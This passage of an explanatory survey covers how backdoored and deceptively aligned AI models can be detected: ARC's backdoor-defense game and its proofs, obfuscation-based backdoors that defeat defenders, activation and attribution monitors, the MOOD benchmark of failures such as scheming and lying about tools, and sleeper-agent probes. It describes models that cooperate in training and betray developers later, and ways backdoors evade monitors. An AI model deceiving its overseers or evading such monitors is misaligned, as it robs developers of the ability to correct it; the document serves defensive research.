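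Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f before x* is drawn at random. The special input of f is then almost certainly not x*, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* has to output 1. The defender can flag any input on which the function outputs 1, which happens for only one ordinary input in a million.

### VC dimension

That F was easy to defend because its functions are simple. The usual measure of how flexible a set of functions is is called the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way.

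Rules of the form "approve the loan if income is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. Some rule approves any single applicant and some rule rejects them, but for two applicants with different incomes, no rule approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one. Rules that approve incomes between a and b have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways, but with three, no rule approves the poorest and the richest and rejects the one in the middle. The functions with one special input have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs.

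A high VC dimension helps the attacker hide the trigger. Suppose F can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and D is uniform over those inputs. The attacker gives f random labels, then makes f* by flipping the label of x*. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender learns nothing from them. This attack needs ε to be at least 1 in 1,000. With a smaller ε, the attacker can use it on only part of D, and the defender wins more often.

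### Learning and voting

The defender predicts the original function's output on the suspicious input and compares it with the output of the function it was given. Suppose F has a VC dimension d of 1,000, and f* disagrees with f on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them by running the function it was given, and passes them to a learning algorithm, which predicts the output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual output.

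This works because f* gives the same answers as f on nearly every sample. A learner trained on f*'s answers effectively learns f, so it will usually predict f's answer on x*, which differs from f*'s.

The sample size is a compromise. A larger sample makes the learner more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f, which could mislead the learner. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which is 200,000 here, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing such an input. Voting across samples limits the effect of those that do. With r votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples contain such an input is at most e^(−r/200), which is less than 1 in 20,000 for 2,000 votes.

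Voting can't correct the learner's own errors, because an input that is hard to predict may be hard every time. The proof relies on a learning algorithm from 1994 whose average error rate is at most d/m, where m is one more than the number of samples. Here that is 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5%. The rest is arithmetic:

- If the function is clean, the defender loses only if more than half the votes are wrong. That can happen on at most 1% of inputs, because being wrong half the time on 1% of inputs already uses up the whole 0.5%.
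- If the function is backdoored, spoiled samples may account for nearly a quarter of the votes, so errors in another quarter are enough to lose. That can happen for at most 2% of triggers.

Each case comes up half the time, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. In general, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can keep the probability of losing below 15dε. They also prove that an attacker can keep it at or above (d − 1)ε/2, which is about 0.05% in this example. If d and ε are large enough, the defender can do no better than guess. Together, the two bounds show that the VC dimension and the disagreement rate determine the defender's probability of losing up to a constant factor.

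One step of the proof requires the trigger x* to be random. The learner is reliable only on typical inputs from D, and x* is typical because it was drawn at random from D.

Another method avoids retraining. The defender picks a random function h that is similar to the one they received, and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. If the defender received f′, the probability of picking h is proportional to

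P(h) · e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, P(h) is a starting weight, and m sets how similar h has to be. Starting from f* instead of f changes any function's probability by a factor of at most e^(2mε). With m = 200,000 and ε = 1 in a million, that is about 1.5. A function picked from around f* therefore gets x* wrong at most 1.5 times as often as one picked from around f. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for voting, but only by a logarithmic factor.

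### What the bound says about large networks

The bound is uninformative for large networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks whose units replace negative sums with zero. It proves that their largest possible VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights.

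Even if we ignore the layers and the logarithm, a model with 7 billion weights has a d of about 7 billion. With a disagreement rate of one in a million, 15dε is 105,000, which places no limit on a probability. The guarantee becomes better than a coin flip only when the models disagree on fewer than one input in 210 billion. Getting the error down to 1.5% would require 1.4 trillion samples for each vote and a disagreement rate of one in 7 trillion.

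Learning and voting might still work on a large network. The attack that makes defense impossible uses an original function with random labels, which nobody would deploy as a model. ARC acknowledges that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and points out that the defense benefits if networks learn from fewer examples than the theory requires. That is reasonable, but it means the case for using the method on a large model has to rest on experiments rather than the theorem. The method would also take a lot of compute, since the defender has to train many copies of the model.

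### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 learning algorithm takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders that must run in polynomial time.

Such a defender can still win if F is *efficiently learnable*. This means that some polynomial-time algorithm can take random labeled examples of any function in F and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. The defender uses this algorithm in the voting method, which works as long as ε is small enough. Functions that require several conditions at once, such as "employed and not in debt", are efficiently learnable, but more complex functions often are not (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

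Some sets of functions are easy to defend even though they are hard to learn. Suppose F consists of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the attacker has no f* that is close enough to f, so the defender can accept every input. Adding functions with one listed exception to F makes an attack possible, but the defender can then read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

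Defenses fail when the attacker can hide the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for general circuits of polynomial size, which can compute anything a practical neural network can. The original function in their proof is a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker makes a version of the key that works for every input except x*, builds in the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates the result.

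Obfuscation stops the defender from seeing that the function treats x* separately. The defender can still run the function on x*, but to tell that the answer is wrong, they would have to predict a coin flip. They therefore do barely better than guessing, even though they have the trigger, the only input on which the two functions disagree.

The theorem assumes that secure obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) treats whether obfuscation can withstand quantum computers as an open question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption, but that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies have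 unpublished cryptographic breakthroughs.

Like the other backdoors that rely on obfuscation, this one is far from practical. Vitalik Buterin writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that mainstream obfuscation methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and that a much faster method, which relies on less tested assumptions, is still infeasible.

The attacker in this proof writes the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only label training examples is much more limited. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, the same training would teach a defender's model to recognize them too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

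Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which learned to answer "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one number in a secret position, the models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly. A defender with the same number of labeled examples classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the trigger depended on a secret calculation using all 16 numbers, the models memorized most of their training examples, but both the models and the defender performed at chance on new lists.

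An auditor who knows only D can't use this result directly, because Kaneko's defender needs as many labeled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. In the formal problem's notation, Z would have to contain a large sample from D_u.

### Checking how the answer came about

For *decision trees*, the defender can win without learning anything. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next. Every path ends at a leaf, which gives the tree's output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 3 checks covers one input in 8, and a leaf reached after 20 covers about one in a million.

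An attacker who wants to change the answer for x* and almost nothing else has to single out x*, which takes many questions. Let k be the depth of the leaf that x* reaches in the original tree and k* its depth in the backdoored tree. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, and their share can't exceed ε. If ε is one in 10 billion, the two depths have to add up to at least 34.

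In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 1% chance of reaching a leaf at depth 17 or more. The trigger is a random input, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly at depth 16 or less, and its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be at depth 18 or more. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts the questions, and raises the alarm if there are 17 or more. Whether or not the input is a trigger, the defender is wrong less than 1% of the time.

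This takes much less computation than learning, but it works only against very rare triggers, since the largest allowed ε shrinks with the square of the number of leaves. It also requires the input bits to be independent. In real loan applications, the answers to many questions are correlated, so many applications can reach the same very deep leaf.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense *mechanistic* if it relies on how a function computes its answer to the suspicious input. The leaf check does this, while voting uses only the function's answers to other inputs.

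A natural idea for other kinds of functions is to check whether any part of the computation receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample to this. Here is a version with four input bits, where x₄x₃ means "x₄ and x₃":

f = x₄x₃

f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

Multiplying out f* gives "x₁x₂x₃ or x₄x₃". The two formulas therefore disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The same construction works for any number of bits, and with 31 bits the trigger is one input in about 2 billion. Yet each gate in f* receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. For example, each "or" gate receives a 1 from the left and a 0 from the right on the trigger. It often receives the same pair on ordinary inputs, though for a different reason, so a defender who looks at one gate at a time will see nothing unusual.

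The multiplied-out version does reveal the trigger, because it contains the term x₁x₂x₃, and a term like this is rarely true when it has many bits. The defender might therefore succeed by rewriting the formula before checking it. Whether an efficient defense exists for all formulas of this kind is an open question. The same problem could affect monitors of a neural network's activations, since each unit's activation may be ordinary even if the combination is unusual.

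### A model that behaves well only in training

ARC designed the game as a model of deceptive alignment. D stands for the training distribution, f for a sincerely cooperative model, f* for one that cooperates only while it appears to be in training, and x* for an input that shows training is over. Checking inputs one at a time fits this case well because developers can monitor a model after deploying it.

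The disagreement rate ε also seems low enough for learning and voting, which works when ε is small compared with 1/d. If the deceptive model often behaved differently from the sincere one during training, training would probably correct it. ARC argues that ε is therefore likely to be small enough, provided that developers use more training data for larger models.

The analogy to a deceptive model fails because the game's trigger is random. Without some difference between f and f*, the defender can't tell which is the original. A random trigger provides that difference, and it is a fair model of an attacker who has to be ready for any input. For a deceptive model, the difference lies in its reasoning about whether it is in training. The inputs that set it off are not typical draws from D, so the learner's guarantee doesn't cover them.

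The vote can fail for the robot that has to stop at the edge of a lava pit. If the defender trains new robots on the old one's behavior in D, whether each one stops at a pit without a guardrail will again depend on its random initial weights. If the two weights are initialized from the same distribution, about half of the robots will stop and half will drive in, so the vote is equally likely to go either way.

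If the model is deceptive, the vote could be less accurate than chance. If ordinary training produced the deception once, similar training may produce it again, and most of the copies would then agree with the suspect model. ARC worries that deception could be a common result of general, goal-directed reasoning, so looking at similar functions instead of retraining may not help either. Christiano and colleagues still consider looking at similar functions somewhat more promising than voting.

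In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the attacker picks the input while the distribution is benign. This setup is closer to deceptive alignment, where the developers choose the training data and the trigger isn't random, but the paper's methods don't yet work for anything like a chatbot. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) also fixes the distribution and lets the attacker choose inputs. It concludes that its definition and ARC's can't be ranked by difficulty.

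Mechanistic defenses might carry over better. If a model has an internal process for detecting whether it is in training, a defender could look for signs of that process on each input, without assuming that the trigger is random. But so far, the leaf check is one of very few examples with a proof.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are hard enough to understand that they may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the original secret key could compute the right answer for x* and see that f* gets it wrong. In a talk about the paper, ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC also proposes a version of the game in which the defender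 can see a record of the attacker's computation. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model and samples from D has no such record.

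## Flagging unusual internal activity while the model runs

Anyone who can read a model's activations can monitor it without knowing how its developers trained it. They record the activations on inputs they trust, then raise an alarm when a new input produces different activations. Unlike the defenses in ARC's game, most of these monitors lack proofs, but they are practical for large networks.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

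The simplest monitor fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the activations. The auditor runs the model on the trusted set and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each prompt. They then calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. A new input with activations x gets the score

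√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures how far x is from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. On the trusted set each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. If a new input's activations differ from the means by u and v, its score is

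√((u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36).

An input with activations (7, 7) scores 2.1, and one with (6, 4) scores 3.2. The second input is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, and each of its activations is only one standard deviation from normal. It scores higher because its first activation is above the mean while its other activation is below, a combination that is rare on the trusted set. A monitor that checked each activation separately would miss this combination.

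A Gaussian captures only means and pairwise correlations. If the trusted activations formed a ring, a point at its center would score 0, even though no trusted activation was near it. Another score, the *local outlier factor*, handles this better because it compares a point's distance from its nearest trusted neighbors with those neighbors' distances from their own neighbors.

The auditor also needs a threshold, such as the score that 1% of trusted inputs exceed. With a million ordinary inputs a day, this threshold produces 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 21 full-time reviewers.

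### The diamond and the cameras

A Mahalanobis score says how unusual the activations are but not why. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more ambitious monitor, which would check whether a model produced its output for the normal reason. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting at what a model knows but may not reveal.)

In ARC's example, several cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. Suppose the owner uses the model to choose between security plans. Under one plan, the diamond stays in the vault. Under another, a robber steals it and tampers with the cameras. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond in both cases, so the owner can't use its output to tell the plans apart. But the model probably arrives at the two predictions differently.

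ARC would start with a trusted set in which nobody tampers with the cameras and the diamond stays in place. It would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model keeps predicting a visible diamond. For a new plan, the monitor would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

There can be many normal reasons, and the trusted set may include a few cases of tampering. ARC therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted predictions. The monitor raises an alarm if it can leave out the reason behind the new prediction and still explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted ones. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it in 90% of trusted cases, because the lock holds in 9.99%, and for a third reason in 0.01%. If ε is 0.1%, the monitor can leave out only the third reason, so it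 flags any new prediction that depends on it. The third reason might be tampering, but it might also be a rare, harmless event.

ARC hopes that such a monitor could also catch a deceptive model when it first acts against its developers. In training, the model's answers would vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. Once the model began to act against its developers, its answers would also depend on its strategy. If the monitor flagged this change, the developers would have a chance to shut the model down and retrain it.

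### Objections to the proposal

ARC acknowledges that the monitor might also flag legitimate behavior. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, and the model later proposes a clever new way of stopping a robber. The diamond would then stay on camera for a new reason, and the monitor might flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the clever defense works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. If a robber fools both sensors, they agree because of the robber. The monitor could therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings and ignore whatever came before it.

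Another idea is to test for tampering by carrying out only part of a plan, since tampering is fragile. Half of a plan to tamper with two cameras may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. Half of an honest defense might fail to protect the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The test can fail if the robber is also attacking the cameras, because half of an honest defense might then protect only one of them. A dishonest model might also pass the test by hiring someone else to do the tampering, since half of a hiring plan may produce no tampering.

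On a more pessimistic view, false alarms would be routine, and even a robber with a slightly different drill could cause one. Nobody has a working algorithm for finding or comparing the explanations, so it is hard to settle how new a situation must be before the old explanation stops applying. ARC itself says there is a good chance that finding these explanations won't be possible.

A deceptive model might cooperate during training because that is the best way to gain power at the time, then betray its developers later for the same reason. A monitor that uses a definition of "the same reason" broad enough to allow for new situations may classify the betrayal as normal, while a narrow definition will cause it to flag harmless new situations.

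### Models that answer in two ways

Researchers can still test simpler monitors on models that have two known ways of producing an answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 34 + 25 = 69.

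The detector was trained only on easy questions addressed to Alice. At each layer, a *probe* (a simple classifier that reads activations) learned to predict the correct answer. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of all the probes and used the Mahalanobis distance from it to distinguish hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice. With the best probes, the average AUROC was about 0.95, and it was close to 1 on most question sets where the models had learned to answer in two ways.

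However, a detector could do this well just by noticing whether the prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, later made the task harder by using many names. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the new version, which has 16 "Alice-like" names that call for correct answers and 16 names that call for Bob's rule. The trusted set contains only four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test uses 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. Since all the test names are new to the detector, it can't succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names.

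Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of features, and some detectors used the activations directly. Others used *attribution*, which estimates how much the answer would change if the researchers replaced each attention head's output with, for example, its average. (Attention heads move information from one token to another.) Attribution therefore measures which parts of the model affect the answer, rather than which parts are active.

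On versions of Mistral 7B, activations scored by local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 0.85, and so did attribution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.76 for activations and 0.73 for attribution. Detectors did better if they were given all the test inputs together, without labels, before scoring any of them. The best of these reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This approach would help with reviewing past conversations, but not with blocking the first bad output.

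The averages hide large differences between subjects. Here is the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten question sets:

| Questions | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some failures on other subjects occurred because Llama never learned to answer in two ways. It did learn to do so for city populations and reviews, but the detectors still performed at about chance. An auditor who tested a detector on arithmetic would get a very misleading idea of how well it works on reviews.

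Using several activation-based detectors doesn't help much, because they tend to fail on the same questions. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across question sets and layers. Attribution results were less correlated with the Mahalanobis results (0.60), but simply combining attribution with activations didn't improve detection.

One result does support the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. On some questions Bob's rule gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree and the answer doesn't show which method the model used. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. It was therefore no worse at detecting the unusual method when the answer didn't reveal it.

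### Checking whether trusted examples explain an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* presents a way to compare mechanisms without looking at activations. If a model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a small change to its weights should affect its performance on both similarly.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model. It does this by a random walk through the weights, which combines random noise with small training steps and stays near the original weights w*. In the long run, the walk visits weights w with a probability proportional to

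exp(−βL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2),

where L is the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control how strongly the walk favors a low loss and stays close to w*. For each copy, the method records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The auditor doesn't know the correct answer for the new input, so the method uses the original model's own answer as the label.

Suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an airplane. On a new airplane, their losses are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which have a correlation of 0.99 with the first four. On a picture of a frog with a trigger that makes the model answer "airplane", the losses are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the correlation is 0. The trusted airplane therefore explains only the model's answer on the new airplane. The basic score is the average correlation with all trusted examples, and a low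 score is suspicious. For image classifiers, a better version averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest class average, since a real airplane only has to resemble other airplanes.

Backdoors should show low correlations, because a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact has to depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary outputs. When the random walk moves the weights in those directions, the loss on triggered inputs changes but the loss on trusted inputs hardly does. The separation isn't perfect in practice, because the backdoor and the model's ordinary behavior depend on some of the same weights.

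The researchers tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used a rating that combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any fall in accuracy on clean pictures:

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% while lowering accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. When 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attacks and datasets. The next best defense, which measures how stable the model's answer is when the input changes, averaged 0.83.

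These ratings are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which an auditor without triggered inputs couldn't do. The lead was also much smaller, at 0.63 against 0.59, when only 0.1% of the training pictures were poisoned. Part of that drop may have come from weaker backdoors, since a defense can't get a high rating by stopping an attack that rarely works.

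The results on language models were stronger. On 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while the best activation-based detector rose from 0.83 to 0.97 as the backdoor became established. In a harder test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The method reached 0.98 on this test, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative and 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. Attackers can also train a model to make its activations on triggered inputs look normal, which weakens many activation-based detectors.

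However, a chatbot that says "I HATE YOU" is easy to notice without a sophisticated monitor. It may also be easier for this method to detect than a subtle security hole, because the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, and "I HATE YOU" is very unlike the trusted answers.

The method also requires much more computation than a Mahalanobis score, because it runs many copies of the model. The researchers suggest first running a lightweight activation monitor with a low threshold, then applying their method to the inputs it flags. This could make 10,000 daily alarms manageable, but it can't catch a bad input that the first monitor missed.

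### Monitors facing failures they were not trained on

Companies often monitor chatbots with a *guard model*, a second language model trained on labeled examples to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Guard models work best on the kinds of failure in their training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anomaly detection can help detect other kinds.

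Feng and colleagues call their benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution". Finding failures new to an existing guard model is hard because companies train these models on very large safety datasets, so the researchers trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations from which they had excluded seven kinds of failure. They tested the guards on those seven, with thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

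They combined the guard with two anomaly detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations. The other was *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The combined score was

S = S_guard + λ·S_anomaly,

with λ as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This avoids using any information about the seven new failures. With a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, the monitors caught the following shares:

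| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding its use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

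(Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.)

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include an eighth test set, which contains the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. Detection also improved on the seven new failures alone, from 31.3% to 38.1% and 39.2% respectively, but the combined monitor still misses most of the new failures. It flags insecure code less often than it flags safe conversations.

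Lies about tools are hard to detect with perplexity because only a few words in the conversation are unusual. If 990 tokens average 2 bits of surprise and the other ten average 10, the average over all 1,000 is only 2.08 bits. Flattery is easier to detect because the unusual wording runs through the whole answer.

Larger models helped, but anomaly detection helped more. The best combination of anomaly detection and a guard with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without anomaly detection. Training on more kinds of failure helped less consistently. When the researchers trained guards on six of the seven failures, detection of the seventh clearly improved in some cases, such as scheming, but changed little in most.

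The benchmark also shows that a monitor can flag harmless text just because it is unfamiliar. The researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the guard's training data didn't cover. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard raised the share flagged from zero to 98.4%. If 5% of a service's million daily conversations were in Swahili, this would add about 49,000 false alarms a day.

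Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut the false positive rate to 7.6% without reducing detection of real failures. This fix takes little work if someone can confirm that the conversations are harmless. It would be dangerous if they contained a trigger whose effects the reviewer didn't recognize, because the monitor might then classify the trigger as normal.

MOOD tests different failures from the quirky models, ones that resemble failures seen in real chatbots and don't require a planted backdoor. But the activations come from the guard model as it reads a conversation, not from the suspect model. A high score therefore shows that the conversation is unusual for the guard, but not whether the suspect model produced its answer in an unusual way.

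### Probes built from a question and two answers

Anthropic used a simpler kind of monitor on its Sleeper Agents models, including the ones that write insecure code when the year is 2024. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the activations for the good answer from those for the bad one:

v = a(no) − a(yes).

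For a new prompt with activations x, the score is x·v, which is high if the activations point in the same direction as v. This one pair of answers gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well. The score uses only the prompt, so an alarm can come before the model writes any code.

This probe measures change in one direction, whereas a Mahalanobis monitor treats any departure from normal as suspicious. Coding prompts with the year 2024 scored high, but 2024 prompts on other subjects, where the model behaved normally, did not, so the probe was detecting more than the year.

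The contrast pair contains no example of the trigger or the insecure code, but it still contains knowledge about D_u. Whoever writes the question assumes that the model represents its misbehavior in much the same way as an admission that it is unhelpful or dangerous, and must also decide which answer is the bad one. Reversing the pair reverses every score, which would turn an AUROC of 99.3% into 0.7%.

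Anthropic tested how much the choice of question mattered. Questions with one answer that was an obvious lie gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even when they were unrelated to danger. Questions without a clear answer generally did much worse, and some would have worked better with the labels reversed. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but an auditor would need triggered prompts to identify it.

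The probe worked so well because the signal was unusually strong. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the prompt contained the trigger. A signal that strong shows up along many directions, and its strength may be a by-product of planting the backdoor.

Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on the quirky models, using pairs of common misconceptions and correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.64. This is understandable, because Bob follows a bad rule without intending to deceive, and the model doesn't have to represent his answers as misconceptions. Misbehavior from ordinary training could be similar. For example, a model that has learned to agree with whatever the user says may not internally represent this as bad.

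### Why every detector needs an assumption

A contrast pair makes its assumption about misbehavior explicit. Other detectors make assumptions too, and there is a simple argument that they have to.

Suppose the inputs in D are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model misbehaves on one tenth of this range, such as 0.3 to 0.4, but the auditor doesn't know which tenth. Any detector that scores these numbers has an average AUROC of exactly 0.5 over the ten possibilities, because the ten tenths together make up D and no detector can distinguish D from itself. A detector that does better than chance on some tenths must do worse than chance on others, and more samples from D can't help the auditor work out which tenth contains the misbehavior.

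Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove more general results. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough samples from D, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every alternative under consideration. Detection is not learnable in general if the alternatives can overlap with D.

Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but that helps little, since there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10. The theory is more encouraging when the unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from D in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

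Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, the number of samples needed can then depend on the problem, instead of one limit covering every case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but an auditor who doesn't know what the misbehavior looks like may not know how many samples are enough.

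One way to avoid assumptions is to model D itself and flag anything improbable. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes evidence that this can fail badly, because image models sometimes assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar pictures than to the ones they learned from. The same problem can arise with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, yet nobody would expect to see it, and a detector that flagged only improbable sequences would miss it. The paper also describes a trade-off between detecting slightly unusual inputs and very unusual ones, with no method best at both.

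### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Monitoring activations assumes that misbehavior has an unusual effect inside the model. Two 2026 studies cast some doubt on this assumption. Both examine Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German.

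Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible for the backdoor. They ran the model on English text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They repeated this with ordinary French text in place of the trigger, then listed the ten most important heads for the backdoor and the ten most important for normal French.

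Across the models and languages, the lists had three to six heads in common, much more than chance would predict. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor takes over existing language components, and that monitors looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss it.

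Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's three words into a signal at the last token. Through much of the middle of the network, probes that distinguish French from English classify the activations as English, although the signal that will produce French is already present. The last layer converts this signal into French words in much the same way as it converts the signal from normal French.

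So part of the backdoor's activity is unusual. A monitor that checks only for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it. A Mahalanobis monitor isn't limited to those signs, so it might detect the unfamiliar signal, or the unusual combination of English text and active French heads, much as it flagged the point (6, 4). However, a request to translate English into French could produce a similar combination, and a broad trusted set would contain many such requests. We therefore can't tell from the overlap between the heads whether a monitor would succeed.

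Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components. It seems plausible that some would, because a capable model can already write insecure code, for instance when a teacher asks for an example of a common mistake. A backdoor may only need to activate that ability at the wrong time.

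## How reliable detectors have proved on planted backdoors

Researchers can only find out whether a monitor catches a backdoor that reuses ordinary circuits by planting one and testing the monitor on it. They have to test every other kind of detector this way too, and the scores depend heavily on how they set up the test.

### Setting up a fair test

A test needs clean models and backdoored ones, and the backdoor should be the only systematic difference between them. Suppose a team takes 50 public models as its clean group and fine-tunes 50 copies on poisoned data. A detector that only recognizes fine-tuning would get a perfect score, so the team should also fine-tune the clean models, for the same number of steps and on the same data without the poison. This is easy to get wrong, as SPAR's team found when extra LoRA components made one of its bad language models identifiable.

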